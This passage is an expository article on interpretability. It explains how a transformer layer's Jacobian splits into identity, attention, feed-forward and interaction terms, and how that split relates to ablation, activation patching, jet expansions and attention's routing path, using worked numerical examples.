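# Separating attention and feed-forward contributions with Jacobians: what it can and cannot show about a pretrained transformer

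## Transformer layers, Jacobians and what it means for a component to have a role

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and nearly all large language models are transformers. It consists of a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention combines information from different positions in the text. The feed-forward network, which many papers call the MLP or FFN, transforms the vector at each position separately. One way to study what each part contributes is to compute the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that relates a small change in the layer's input to the resulting change in its output. The chain rule splits this matrix into a sum of four terms, one for the input that the layer carries forward unchanged, one for the path through attention, one for the path through the feed-forward network, and an interaction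 term for the path through both.

The split needs only a model's weights and some text, so researchers can compute it without first choosing a task or writing test questions. It is less clear how much the split reveals about a component's role, because "role" can mean at least three things, and a measured role may come from the architecture, either stage of training, or the measurement method.

### The transformer layer

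Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these models in terms of their residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every part of every layer adds its output. The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. At any later point, it is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). Its value at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

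One layer then does two additions:

mᵢ = xᵢ + A(X)ᵢ

yᵢ = mᵢ + F(mᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the hidden state that enters the layer at position i, X is the hidden states at all positions, and yᵢ is the hidden state that leaves the layer at position i. A is the attention sub-block and F is the feed-forward sub-block, each including its normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Early transformers normalised the output of each sub-block. Modern ones normalise the input instead, which is called pre-normalisation, so there is a path from xᵢ to yᵢ on which the only operation is addition.

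Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For position i, a head computes an attention weight aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i. It scores each j by comparing a query vector computed from xᵢ with a key vector computed from xⱼ, then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Leaving normalisation aside, the head's output is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, where W is a learned matrix. Elhage and colleagues describe moving information between tokens as the fundamental action of a head, and they treat where the information comes from as separable from what information is moved.

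The feed-forward network multiplies mᵢ by one learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second learned matrix. Many recent models add a gate, which is a further product between the two matrices. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the neurons. Every position uses the same matrices, and the network passes nothing between positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the usual contrast between attention, which carries information across residual streams, and the feed-forward network, which computes within one. This contrast is accurate but incomplete, because mᵢ already contains whatever attention has brought from other positions, so the feed-forward network can respond to information from a distant word.

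After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Base models, fine-tuned models and checkpoints

Training begins from random weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token better across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, more selective data. Supervised fine-tuning produces an instruction-tuned model, typically from pairs of instructions and good responses, as *When Long Helps Short* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to see when a property of the model appeared.

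Zheng and colleagues start from a model that has "Base" in its name but had already been fine-tuned. Its developers made it by continuing the pretraining of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model on long documents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it studies both base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. It also studies pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B.

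### The Jacobian

Take a function with two inputs and two outputs:

f(a, b) = (ab, a + b²/2)

At a = 1 and b = 3 the output is (3, 5.5). The first output has derivative b with respect to a, and derivative a with respect to b, which gives 3 and 1. For the second output the derivatives are 1 and b, so 1 and 3. The Jacobian at this point collects them, with one row for each output and one column for each input:

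```
J = | 3  1 |
    | 1  3 |
```

Linearisation means using this matrix in place of the function near the chosen point: f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + Ju. If both inputs rise by 0.1, the approximation gives a rise of 0.4 in both outputs, while the actual rises are 0.41 and 0.405. If both inputs rise by 1, it gives 4 and 4, while the actual rises are 5 and 4.5. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (2021) states more generally that the error grows with distance from the point where the matrix was evaluated. In this example, a step ten times as long makes the error a hundred times as large.

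The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. Here they are 4 (when both inputs rise by the same amount) and 2 (when one rises and the other falls by the same amount). The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 4, and measures the strongest response to an input change of fixed length. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values, which here is √20, about 4.47. The two norms can rank matrices differently. For example, a matrix with a single non-zero singular value of 4 has a larger spectral norm than one with a hundred singular values of 1 (4 against 1), but a smaller Frobenius norm (4 against 10).

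With 1,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the full Jacobian J of a transformer layer has about 17 trillion entries. Researchers therefore often work with Jacobian-vector products, Ju for one chosen direction u, which software can compute without building J. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines this product as a directional derivative, the limit of (f(x + δu) − f(x))/δ as δ shrinks to zero. *You Only Linearize Once* (2022) describes it as how the output changes when the input is perturbed "a bit in some direction".

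### Ablation and activation patching

Removing a component is not a small change, and researchers usually measure its effect directly. In an ablation, they remove or replace the component's output and see how the model's behaviour changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on some other text. Activation patching is a form of the third option in which researchers choose both inputs and copy a component's output from one run into the other. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying a feed-forward output from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

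The choice of replacement matters. Zeros can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use, as Ferrando and colleagues warn. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all the usual replacements on one scale, where +1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal from a prompt with the opposite answer. Zero and mean ablation land at points on this scale that vary by prompt and that the experimenter does not control.

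Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this is not repair. In four instruction-tuned models, they disturbed the one or two neurons that carried most of a true-or-false judgement and measured the response in 81 later directions, mostly single neurons. Of these, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the disturbance, and 52 of those counteracted the main signal. This opposition was already present before ablation, which only lifted it. They chose the 81 directions for their visible link to words for truth and falsity, so the share that counteracts the signal may not hold elsewhere.

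### Three meanings of "role"

A component may have a role in the sense that a small change to its input changes the output. A Jacobian measures this sensitivity.

A component's role may be to supply a large share of the current output. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum of one term per component, if we treat the final normalisation as fixed. Multiplying a component's output by a token's unembedding vector gives the component's direct contribution to that token's logit. Ferrando and colleagues call this method direct logit attribution.

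A component may also have a role in the sense that the model performs worse without it. Li and Subramani call this necessity, and measure it as how much more accuracy drops when they ablate a set of components than when they ablate a random set of the same size and make-up. Even a clearly necessary set may not be specific to the task. With one of their two methods for choosing attention heads and feed-forward networks, ablating the set chosen for a task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the sets chosen for other tasks.

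Sensitivity and contribution can differ even in very simple cases. At p = q = 0, the function sin(p) + cos(q) equals 1, and all of that comes from the second term. Yet the derivative is 1 with respect to p and 0 with respect to q. An appendix to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses an example with these derivatives, and adds that sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is in units of output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a one-variable case in which the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, although only the input could have raised the output.

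If a feed-forward network in a transformer adds the same vector whatever its input, its Jacobian is zero. Its contribution may still be large, and replacing its output with zeros may severely damage the model's performance. Replacing its output with its average changes nothing, because the average is that same vector. Whether the network has a role therefore depends on whether we judge it by its Jacobian, by the size of its contribution, or by ablation, and if by ablation, on which kind.

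Sensitivity and contribution also diverge in real networks. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a chaotic system whose equations are known, so they could work out the correct sensitivities and contributions separately. Methods for estimating one did not approximate the other, and the network's values could be furthest from the correct ones where it forecast best. The network was a plain feed-forward one with three inputs, so this result is more about the methods than about transformers. It still means that a Jacobian split is primarily evidence about sensitivity, and that drawing conclusions about contribution or necessity from it requires further argument.

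### Where an apparent role can come from

Some roles hold for any weights. The derivative of the feed-forward output at one position with respect to its input at another is exactly zero in both trained and random models, so we learn nothing about pretraining by finding this in a pretrained model. The architecture can also favour a role without forcing it. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze the query and key matrices at their random starting values, trained everything else, and still found induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. They conclude that the architecture has a built-in bias towards such mechanisms. Because the other weights were trained, however, the result reflects both architecture and training.

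An intrinsic role is one that is present in the base model. It can be learned in pretraining or forced by the architecture. A learned role should be absent from an untrained control (the same measurement with random weights) and should emerge somewhere along the pretraining checkpoints.

Fine-tuning is a third possibility. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on short conversations and another on long documents. Replacing only the attention weights of the short-conversation model with those of the long-document model raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 54.7% to 67.8%. Someone who examined only the long-document model could easily have attributed the difference to pretraining.

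Finally, a component's apparent role may be an artifact of the measurement method. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with two attribution methods, both of which approximate the effect of patching, and the scores correlated at only 0.36. Changing the method also altered which components were picked more than changing the task did. The sets that the two methods picked for one task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the sets that one method picked for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

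*Robust Explainability* (2021) describes a common safeguard, which is to replace all learned weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. A method fails the test if its results stay the same. The test is harder to interpret for a Jacobian split, because a pattern that persists with random weights does not come from training but could be either an artefact of the method or a real consequence of the architecture. The test alone is not enough to determine which.

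### The claim that attention handles context and feed-forward layers store knowledge

In the best-known account of the two sub-blocks, attention handles the context and the feed-forward layers store what the model knows. The claim about feed-forward layers comes largely from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They noted that each neuron pairs a "key", the column of the first matrix that determines when the neuron is active, with a "value", the row of the second matrix that it then adds to the output. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every key. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and in the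 upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

The evidence about values was thinner. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top one matched the token that followed the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched up to layer 10, but in higher layers agreement rose to about 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% they give for chance. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's combined prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its neurons.

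None of this is quite knowledge of facts about the world. The patterns also span whole passages, and a feed-forward network can match them only because attention has already gathered information from the earlier words. Later papers nonetheless cite the work as evidence for a stronger claim. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, credit it with showing that feed-forward layers retrieve associations that support factual recall.

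*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) tests a more careful version of the claim, that feed-forward layers learn simple associations with the last token (after "in", expect "the") and attention works out answers from the context. The paper counts recalling a fact as reasoning from context, because the model has to combine the subject and the relation in the prompt. One of its examples goes against the loose form of the claim. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B assigns a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". Replacing feed-forward weights with a low-rank approximation, which removes detail, lowered the probability of "the" to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" to 0.300. If those weights had stored the fact, the approximation should have made "Spain" less likely.

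Attention moves context between positions by construction, so the empirical part of the claim to test is that feed-forward layers hold the knowledge in trained models. Whether that is true may depend on what counts as knowledge and which of the three meanings of "role" we use.

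## Splitting one layer's Jacobian into attention, feed-forward and interaction terms

A layer updates its hidden states with two additions, each of which has a simple Jacobian. Written without brackets, A is the Jacobian of the attention sub-block A(X), and F is the Jacobian of the feed-forward sub-block F(m). Both act on the hidden states of all positions, stacked into one vector.

A small change u in the layer's input changes attention's output by Au. The residual stream also carries u forward as it is, so the state between the two sub-blocks changes by u + Au, which is (I + A)u, where I is the identity matrix. In the same way, a small change v in that intermediate state changes the layer's output by (I + F)v. The chain rule puts the two steps together:

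J = (I + F)(I + A) = I + A + F + FA

The product FA is the interaction term, which covers changes that pass through attention and then through the feed-forward network. There is no AF term, because a layer's attention runs before its feed-forward network. The split is exact for any pre-normalisation layer that runs its sub-blocks in sequence.

The hidden state at position j affects the output at a later position i only through Aᵢⱼ + FᵢAᵢⱼ, where Fᵢ is the feed-forward Jacobian at position i. The terms I and F contribute nothing because they keep positions separate. The interaction term FᵢAᵢⱼ therefore contains the feed-forward network's entire response to changes that this layer's attention brings from other positions. If we assign that term to attention, feed-forward networks will appear to respond only to their own position in every model, trained or not.

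### A one-number example

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, with A = 0.5 and F = −0.4. Then

J = 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.9

Leaving out the interaction term would give 1.1, so the layer would seem to amplify small changes by 10% when it actually shrinks them by 10%.

In an example layer, the input is x = 2, attention adds 0.5x − 2, and the feed-forward network adds −0.2m². Attention therefore adds −1, so m = 1. The feed-forward network then adds −0.2, so the output is 0.8. The slope of −0.2m² is −0.4m, so F is −0.4 at m = 1. If attention had added nothing, m would have been 2 and F would have been −0.8. The value of F therefore depends on where attention has moved the hidden state, even though the term seems to belong to the feed-forward network alone.

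This dependence is separate from the interaction term. Suppose attention added −1 for every input. A and FA would both be zero, so the split would attribute everything except the identity to the feed-forward network. Yet attention would still make F −0.4 instead of −0.8.

How much this matters in trained models varies by layer. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, scored each layer by how much the feed-forward output changes when the network receives x instead of x plus attention's output. They then rewired some layers so that the feed-forward network received x. In GPT-2-large, rewiring the 18 lowest-scoring of the 36 layers raised the language-modelling loss by 0.02, while rewiring four high-scoring layers raised it by 0.29. The score measures changes in the feed-forward network's output, so a low score does not guarantee that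 the network's derivative is also the same at both points.

Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, cut all of these same-layer connections in GPT-2 at once. This made the model much worse, but removing attention altogether did far more damage. They point out that earlier layers' attention outputs still reach a feed-forward network through the residual stream. A feed-forward network can therefore depend heavily on attention but little on the attention in its own layer, and a single layer's interaction term captures only this same-layer dependence.

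### Layers that run both sub-blocks in parallel

Some models give both sub-blocks the same input and add up the results, so a layer computes x + A(x) + F(x). *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) contrasts this parallel block with the standard sequential one. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes a 20-billion-parameter model built this way, mainly for speed. An earlier implementation had gained 15% in throughput, with similar loss early in training. GPT-NeoX-20B was meant to use one shared normalisation for both sub-blocks, but a coding oversight gave each its own. The split is the same either way:

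J = I + A + F

There is no interaction term, and F is evaluated at x, which this layer's attention has not yet changed. With the example's derivatives, J is 1.1 instead of 0.9.

A parallel layer has no product of attention and feed-forward terms within the layer, but such products still appear across layers. The Jacobian of two consecutive parallel layers is (I + A₂ + F₂)(I + A₁ + F₁), which contains F₂A₁, the path through attention in layer 1 and the feed-forward network in layer 2. If a parallel model shows a smaller interaction within each layer than a sequential one, this may therefore only mean that the interaction occurs across layers instead.

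### Who gets the interaction term

In a sequential layer, anyone who wants one figure for attention and one for the feed-forward network has to decide what to do with FA. In the example, the decision changes the answer:

| Treatment of FA | Attention | Feed-forward network | Interaction | Larger in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to attention | 0.3 | −0.4 | none | Feed-forward |
| Goes to the feed-forward network | 0.5 | −0.6 | none | Feed-forward |
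| Half to each | 0.4 | −0.5 | none | Feed-forward |
| Stays separate | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | Attention |

Assigning the interaction term FA to attention measures what the layer's response would lose without attention's response, since setting A to zero while holding F fixed removes A + FA from J. The same argument supports assigning FA to the feed-forward network, since setting F to zero removes F + FA. Using both arguments at once counts FA twice. In the example, the two figures would be 0.3 and −0.6, which sum to −0.3, but J differs from the identity by only −0.1. Sharing FA equally avoids double counting, but nothing about the layer makes one half the right fraction.

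Reporting FA separately loses no information and shows whether the choice of convention matters. If FA is smaller than the gap between the sizes of A and F, none of these conventions can reverse their order. Here FA has size 0.2 and the gap is 0.1, so the order could depend on the convention. The spectral norm of FA is at most the product of the norms of F and A, so the choice matters little in layers where either response is weak. The same product appears in a worst-case bound for a whole layer in Emadi (2026), *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, which limits the layer's response to at most (1 + a)(1 + f), where a and f bound the two sub-blocks' own responses. In the example that gives 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, more than twice the true 0.9, because the bound ignores signs and so does not account for the two sub-blocks' opposing effects.

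Even when a Jacobian splits completely into parts, some quantities computed from it do not. In *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, Do and Thai (2026) study growth, the squared length of a change after a layer minus its squared length before. They split attention into parts and find that the parts of the Jacobian add up to the whole, but their effects on growth generally do not. The effects on growth don't add up in our example either. Attention alone would give 1.5² − 1 = 1.25 and the feed-forward network alone 0.6² − 1 = −0.64, which sum to 0.61. The actual layer gives 0.9² − 1 = −0.19, so it shrinks changes even though the sum is positive.

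Activation patching involves a similar choice, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. A researcher can run the model on an altered prompt and restore one component's output from the original prompt, or run it on the original prompt and corrupt one component's output by substituting its output from the altered prompt. Only the corrupting procedure includes an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differed by one word, the two procedures ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). On prompts where the model must name the person who receives an object, which were altered more heavily, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15.

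Both rankings underrate some heads. Corrupting gives low scores to backup heads that take over when others fail, and restoring gives scores near zero to heads whose work depends on other heads being active too.

This interaction differs from FA. It comes from curvature, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it vanishes when everything downstream is affine (a linear map plus a constant). FA does not vanish in that case. If the feed-forward network in the example added −0.4m, FA would still be −0.2. Both patching procedures let the feed-forward network respond to the patched attention output and count that response as part of attention's effect, so both assign FA to attention. A researcher who compares patching results with a Jacobian split should use the same convention for both, or the results may disagree only because they assign FA differently.

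### From one layer to many

The Jacobian of a stack of L layers is the product of L brackets like the one above. Expanding the product gives 4ᴸ terms, since each layer contributes I, A, F or FA. Each term corresponds to a path that passes through or skips each of the 2L sub-blocks.

A model with 12 layers has 16,777,216 such paths. Only 24 of them pass through exactly one sub-block, and 276 pass through exactly two. Of those 276, 12 are the interaction terms of single layers, 66 pass through attention and then a feed-forward network in a later layer, and 66 pass through a feed-forward network and then attention in a later layer. More than 99.9% of all paths pass through at least one sub-block of each kind. These counts don't measure the size of each path's contribution, and long paths may contribute very little, but the problem of how to divide interaction terms between attention and feed-forward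 networks grows with depth. A model with 32 layers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ paths, which is too many to list.

Emadi writes the product of Jacobians for a stack of sub-blocks as the identity, plus the sum of the sub-blocks' Jacobians, plus an exact remainder that contains all paths through more than one sub-block, and warns that this remainder need not be small. One of the paper's examples is a chain of steps on a single number, which alternately add and subtract a fixed fraction of the current value. With a fraction of one half, the steps multiply the number by 1.5 and 0.5 in turn. Each pair of steps therefore multiplies it by 0.75, and after 20 steps only about 6% of a change to the starting number remains. The single-step terms cancel exactly, so an approximation that ignores the remainder would leave the whole change intact.

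### Jet Expansions

*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits up the model's computation instead of its Jacobian. If every sub-block were linear, a model with n residual sub-blocks would equal the sum of 2ⁿ paths from input to output. With two sub-blocks in each of L layers, that is again 4ᴸ paths. This fails in a real model because a nonlinear sub-block's output on a sum is not the sum of its outputs on the parts.

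Their method, Jet Expansions, handles this with jets, which are Taylor series cut off after a chosen order and treated as functions. Suppose a network has two blocks, the embedding is x₀ and the first block adds x₁, so the second block receives x₀ + x₁. The method approximates the second block with two jets, one centred on x₀ and one on x₁, and takes their weighted average. It then does the same at the output, where the contributions are the embedding, the first block's output and the two terms of that average. This gives four paths: one that skips both blocks, one through each block alone and one through both.

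Applying this procedure at every block produces the full set of paths, whose number grows exponentially with the number of blocks. In practice, the user chooses the centres and blocks at which to expand, which determines the few paths to examine. Everything else goes into an explicit remainder, defined as the model's actual output minus the sum of the chosen paths, so the paths and remainder always add up exactly to the model's output, however few paths are chosen.

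However, the remainder can be large. In the one-number example, the feed-forward network receives 2 from the residual stream and −1 from attention, and it outputs −0.2. A first-order jet centred on 2 predicts 0 for the actual input of 1, and one centred on −1 predicts 0.6. Equal weights give 0.3, which leaves a remainder of −0.5, larger in magnitude than the output itself. Even the best possible weights leave a remainder of −0.2, which is the whole output. Second-order jets would be exact here, but only because this feed-forward network is quadratic. Chen, Xu and colleagues note that a higher order does not in general make the remainder vanish, because the user chooses the centres. The remainder is zero for linear networks from the first order on. Networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) also have an exact first-order expansion, provided the weights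 can vary with the input.

The expansion often fit the model well on particular sentences. Over 100 sentences, its logits had average cosine similarities with the model's mostly between 0.85 and 1 across GPT-2, GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo 2.7B. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it would miss an error that scaled all the logits by the same factor. When the researchers instead extracted tables of which token tends to follow which, they expected large remainders, since a model does much more than look at the previous token. They argue that an isolated path can still be informative, which seems fair for finding out what that path does. An isolated path is less useful for dividing credit between attention and feed-forward networks, because a large remainder leaves much of the credit unassigned.

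The terms of a Jacobian are also less independent than they look. Chen, Xu and colleagues show that the paths from multiplying out a residual network's Jacobian are parts of one derivative, not separate computations from input to output. Each factor is evaluated at a hidden state that all earlier blocks helped to produce, just as F in a single layer depends on how attention has changed m.

### Removing a head while the feed-forward network recomputes

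For ablation, Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives an exact formula for the interaction. Let η be the part of an attention head's output that we remove. The state before the feed-forward network changes from m to m − η. An additive account, which treats components as independent, would leave the feed-forward output as it was. In the actual network it changes by

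Δ = F(m − η) − F(m) = −F′(m)η − R

where F′(m) is the Jacobian F from the four-term split, taken at the original m. The remainder is

R = ∫₀¹ [F′(m − tη) − F′(m)] η dt

R adds up how much the feed-forward Jacobian changes along the straight line from m to m − η. If Λ bounds the curvature of the feed-forward sub-block on that line, the size of R is at most Λ times the square of the size of η.

In the one-number example, removing attention takes away −1, so m rises from 1 to 2. The feed-forward output goes from −0.2 to −0.8, so Δ is −0.6. The first-order term is −(−0.4)(−1) = −0.4, and R is 0.2. The layer's output rises by 0.4, with +1 from the loss of attention's output and −0.6 from the feed-forward network's response. Under an additive account, the output would rise by 1.

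Khemais's first-order term uses the same matrix F as the interaction term FA, but multiplies it by the output that the head loses, Δ, instead of by attention's response to a small change. A head whose output is large but constant therefore contributes nothing to FA and still gives a large Δ. Only R is second order, although the interaction is also described that way in one sentence of the theorem. Halving η halves the first-order term and reduces the bound on R to a quarter of its value.

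Δ is zero when we remove only the feed-forward network, because m stays the same. Removing the feed-forward network subtracts exactly the output it had, including whatever it computed from attention's contribution. Removing an attention head also changes what the feed-forward network computes, because that network runs after attention. The zero applies only to the layer's own output, and later layers can still respond to the loss of either sub-block.

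A follow-up paper, Khemais (2026), *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives a formula for computing Λ from the weights of the feed-forward network and its normalisation. On five small trained transformers, no sampled curvature exceeded the formula's value, but that value was 650 to 2,400 times larger than the largest curvature found. The formula therefore guarantees that R shrinks with the square of η, but it is too loose to give much idea of how large R is.

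The interaction can also change what a model does, as the same small transformers show. Each prompt listed pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and a token. The marker indicated whether the token was a key, to be taken literally, or a fixed substitute that the model had to translate back into a key. In one of the five networks, removing a single direction from one head's output made the model translate tokens it should have taken literally on 93% of the relevant prompts, while it still handled 96.3% of the substitutes correctly. When Khemais also removed the key directions of the same layer's feed-forward network, the error reversed, and the model took 97.7% of the substitutes literally but was right on 99.7% of the literal tokens. If each component's contribution were fixed, the additional removal could not have reversed the error in this way, and Khemais attributes the reversal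 to the interaction.

Across 39 combinations of removed components, the additive account predicted the edited network less well when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 combinations seemed to show a clear threshold below which the account worked, but the threshold disappeared when Khemais added the other 25.

### Edits in different layers

When the removed components lie in different layers, the follow-up paper separates two departures from the additive account. One is the sum of the errors that the account makes for each layer's edit on its own. The other is a cross-layer remainder, which appears only when the edits happen together. For two layers, let H(t₁, t₂) be the model's score (the logit of one answer minus that of another) after a fraction t₁ of the edit in the earlier layer and a fraction t₂ of the edit in the later one. The cross-layer remainder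 is then exactly

H(1,1) − H(1,0) − H(0,1) + H(0,0) = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂²H/∂t₁∂t₂ dt₁ dt₂

The left side compares making both edits with making each one separately. The mixed second derivative on the right measures how the effect of one edit changes as the other is applied.

The same identity holds for any two edits to a smooth model, so we can check it on the one-number layer by removing attention and the feed-forward network instead of components in two layers. The output is 2 with both removed, 1.2 with only attention removed, 1 with only the feed-forward network removed, and 0.8 with neither removed, so the left side is 2 − 1.2 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.6. The mixed derivative is 0.4(1 + t₁), whose average over the square is also 0.6. At the unedited model it is only 0.4, so even a second derivative taken there would underestimate the interaction by a third.

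Khemais measured both departures from additivity in the small transformers, using 18 combinations that spanned at least two of their four layers. The sum of the single-layer errors had a median size of 0.31 logits, and the cross-layer remainder had a median size of 0.59. The median total was only 0.30 because the two often partly cancelled. In one case, which combined a head from each of two layers, the single-layer errors had a median of 3.85 logits, while the total had a median of 0.11. Someone who measured only the single-layer errors would have expected the additive account to fail badly in that case.

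The identity lacks a usable bound. The earlier edit affects the later layer through every layer in between, so bounding the integral requires a bound on the Jacobian of all those layers together. Khemais has a bound for the feed-forward half of each layer, and one for how a single attention head responds to a change at one earlier token. The version of the attention bound that uses only the weights was typically about 170,000 times larger than the response measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained and fine-tuned model. Chaining such bounds multiplies their slack at every layer, and Khemais has not tested whether the result would still be informative after several layers. For the same reason, there is no useful bound on how much removing one head in an early layer changes the final output. Khemais also found no rule that predicts the sign of the cross-layer remainder.

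## Inside attention's Jacobian: changed content and changed attention weights

The attention term A in the four-term split combines two responses. When an earlier token's hidden state changes, attention passes on different content from that token. It may also give that token more or less weight, which changes every other token's weight too. A calculation that leaves out the change in weights can badly misstate the size of attention's response and sometimes gets its sign wrong.

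### One head's response to an earlier token

A single attention head at position i has query q = W_Q xᵢ and keys kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, where each x is the normalised vector that attention reads. A change in the hidden state therefore passes through the normalisation's Jacobian first. The content the head passes on from position j is the value vector vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. The score of position j is q·kⱼ/√d_h, where d_h is the number of entries in a key. The scores determine the attention weights pⱼ, and the head's output is a = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ. The model then multiplies each head's output by a fixed matrix and adds the results, so the heads' Jacobians combine in the same way.

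Now change the vector of an earlier token, xⱼ, by a small amount u. The value changes by W_V u, and pⱼ times that reaches the output. The key changes as well, which changes the score of position j by

δ = (W_Kᵀq)·u/√d_h

No other score changes. The softmax raises the weight of position j by pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)δ and lowers the weight of every other position m by pₘpⱼδ. If we multiply each of these changes by the value at its position and add them up, the result is pⱼ(vⱼ − a)δ. The head's full response is therefore

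∂a/∂xⱼ = pⱼW_V + pⱼ(vⱼ − a) ⊗ (W_Kᵀq)/√d_h

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product. Applying this matrix to u gives the vector on the left of ⊗, multiplied by the dot product of u with the vector on the right. The first term is the value path and the second is the routing path. The formula is exact, and several papers derive it using different names for the terms. In *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, Hankemeier and Schilling (2026) call the second term the weight path, while Do and Thai call it gating.

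Attention weights sum to one, so the norms of the value path over all positions add up to the norm of W_V. The queries and keys can change how this total is divided among tokens, but they cannot increase it. The routing path has no such limit, because its norm also depends on the norm of the query. However, it has rank one, so it responds to changes along only one direction, W_Kᵀq, and moves the output along only one line, towards vⱼ or away from it.

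The gap vⱼ − a equals (1 − pⱼ) times the difference between vⱼ and the weighted average of the other values, so the routing path scales with pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). For a given query and difference in values, it is largest when pⱼ is 1/2 and goes to zero as pⱼ approaches 0 or 1.

### A two-token example

Suppose all vectors are single numbers and a head attends to two tokens. The current token has value 0 and score 0, and we hold its query fixed. The earlier token has hidden state x. Its value is also x, because W_V is 1, and its score is −x ln 3. Its attention weight is then 1/(1 + 3ˣ), and the head's output is x/(1 + 3ˣ).

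At x = 1 the attention weight is 0.25, so the value path contributes 0.25 to the derivative. The values differ by 1 and the score falls by ln 3 for each unit of x, so the routing path contributes 0.25 × 0.75 × (−ln 3), or about −0.206. The total is about 0.044. Freezing the attention weights would leave only the value path and overstate the head's sensitivity almost sixfold. The head would then wrongly appear more sensitive than a feed-forward network with a slope of 0.1 for the same change.

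| x | Attention weight | Output | Value path | Routing path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.206 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.198 | −0.098 |

At x = 0 the two tokens have the same value, so moving weight between them doesn't change the output, and the value path accounts for the whole response. At x = 2 the value path has the wrong sign. A further rise in x lowers the output because the token's attention weight falls proportionally faster than its content grows. A linear forecast from x = 1 with frozen weights gives an output of 0.5 at x = 2, while the actual output is 0.2.

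The routing path can also reinforce the value path. If the product of slope and value gap at x = 1 were +ln 3 with the same weights, the total would be 0.456, and freezing the weights would understate the response by nearly half. No fixed factor can therefore correct a value-only calculation. This limitation applies to detached Jacobians, which contain only the value path because they hold attention weights fixed, along with gates and normalisation factors.

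### When the current token itself changes

A change to the current token also changes the query, and this can affect every score at once. The score of position m changes by kₘ·(W_Q u)/√d_h. The softmax responds only to differences between these changes, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights as they were. Each weight changes by pₘ times the amount by which its own score change exceeds the weighted average. The resulting change in the output is

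Σₘ pₘ(vₘ − a)(kₘ − k̄)ᵀ W_Q u/√d_h

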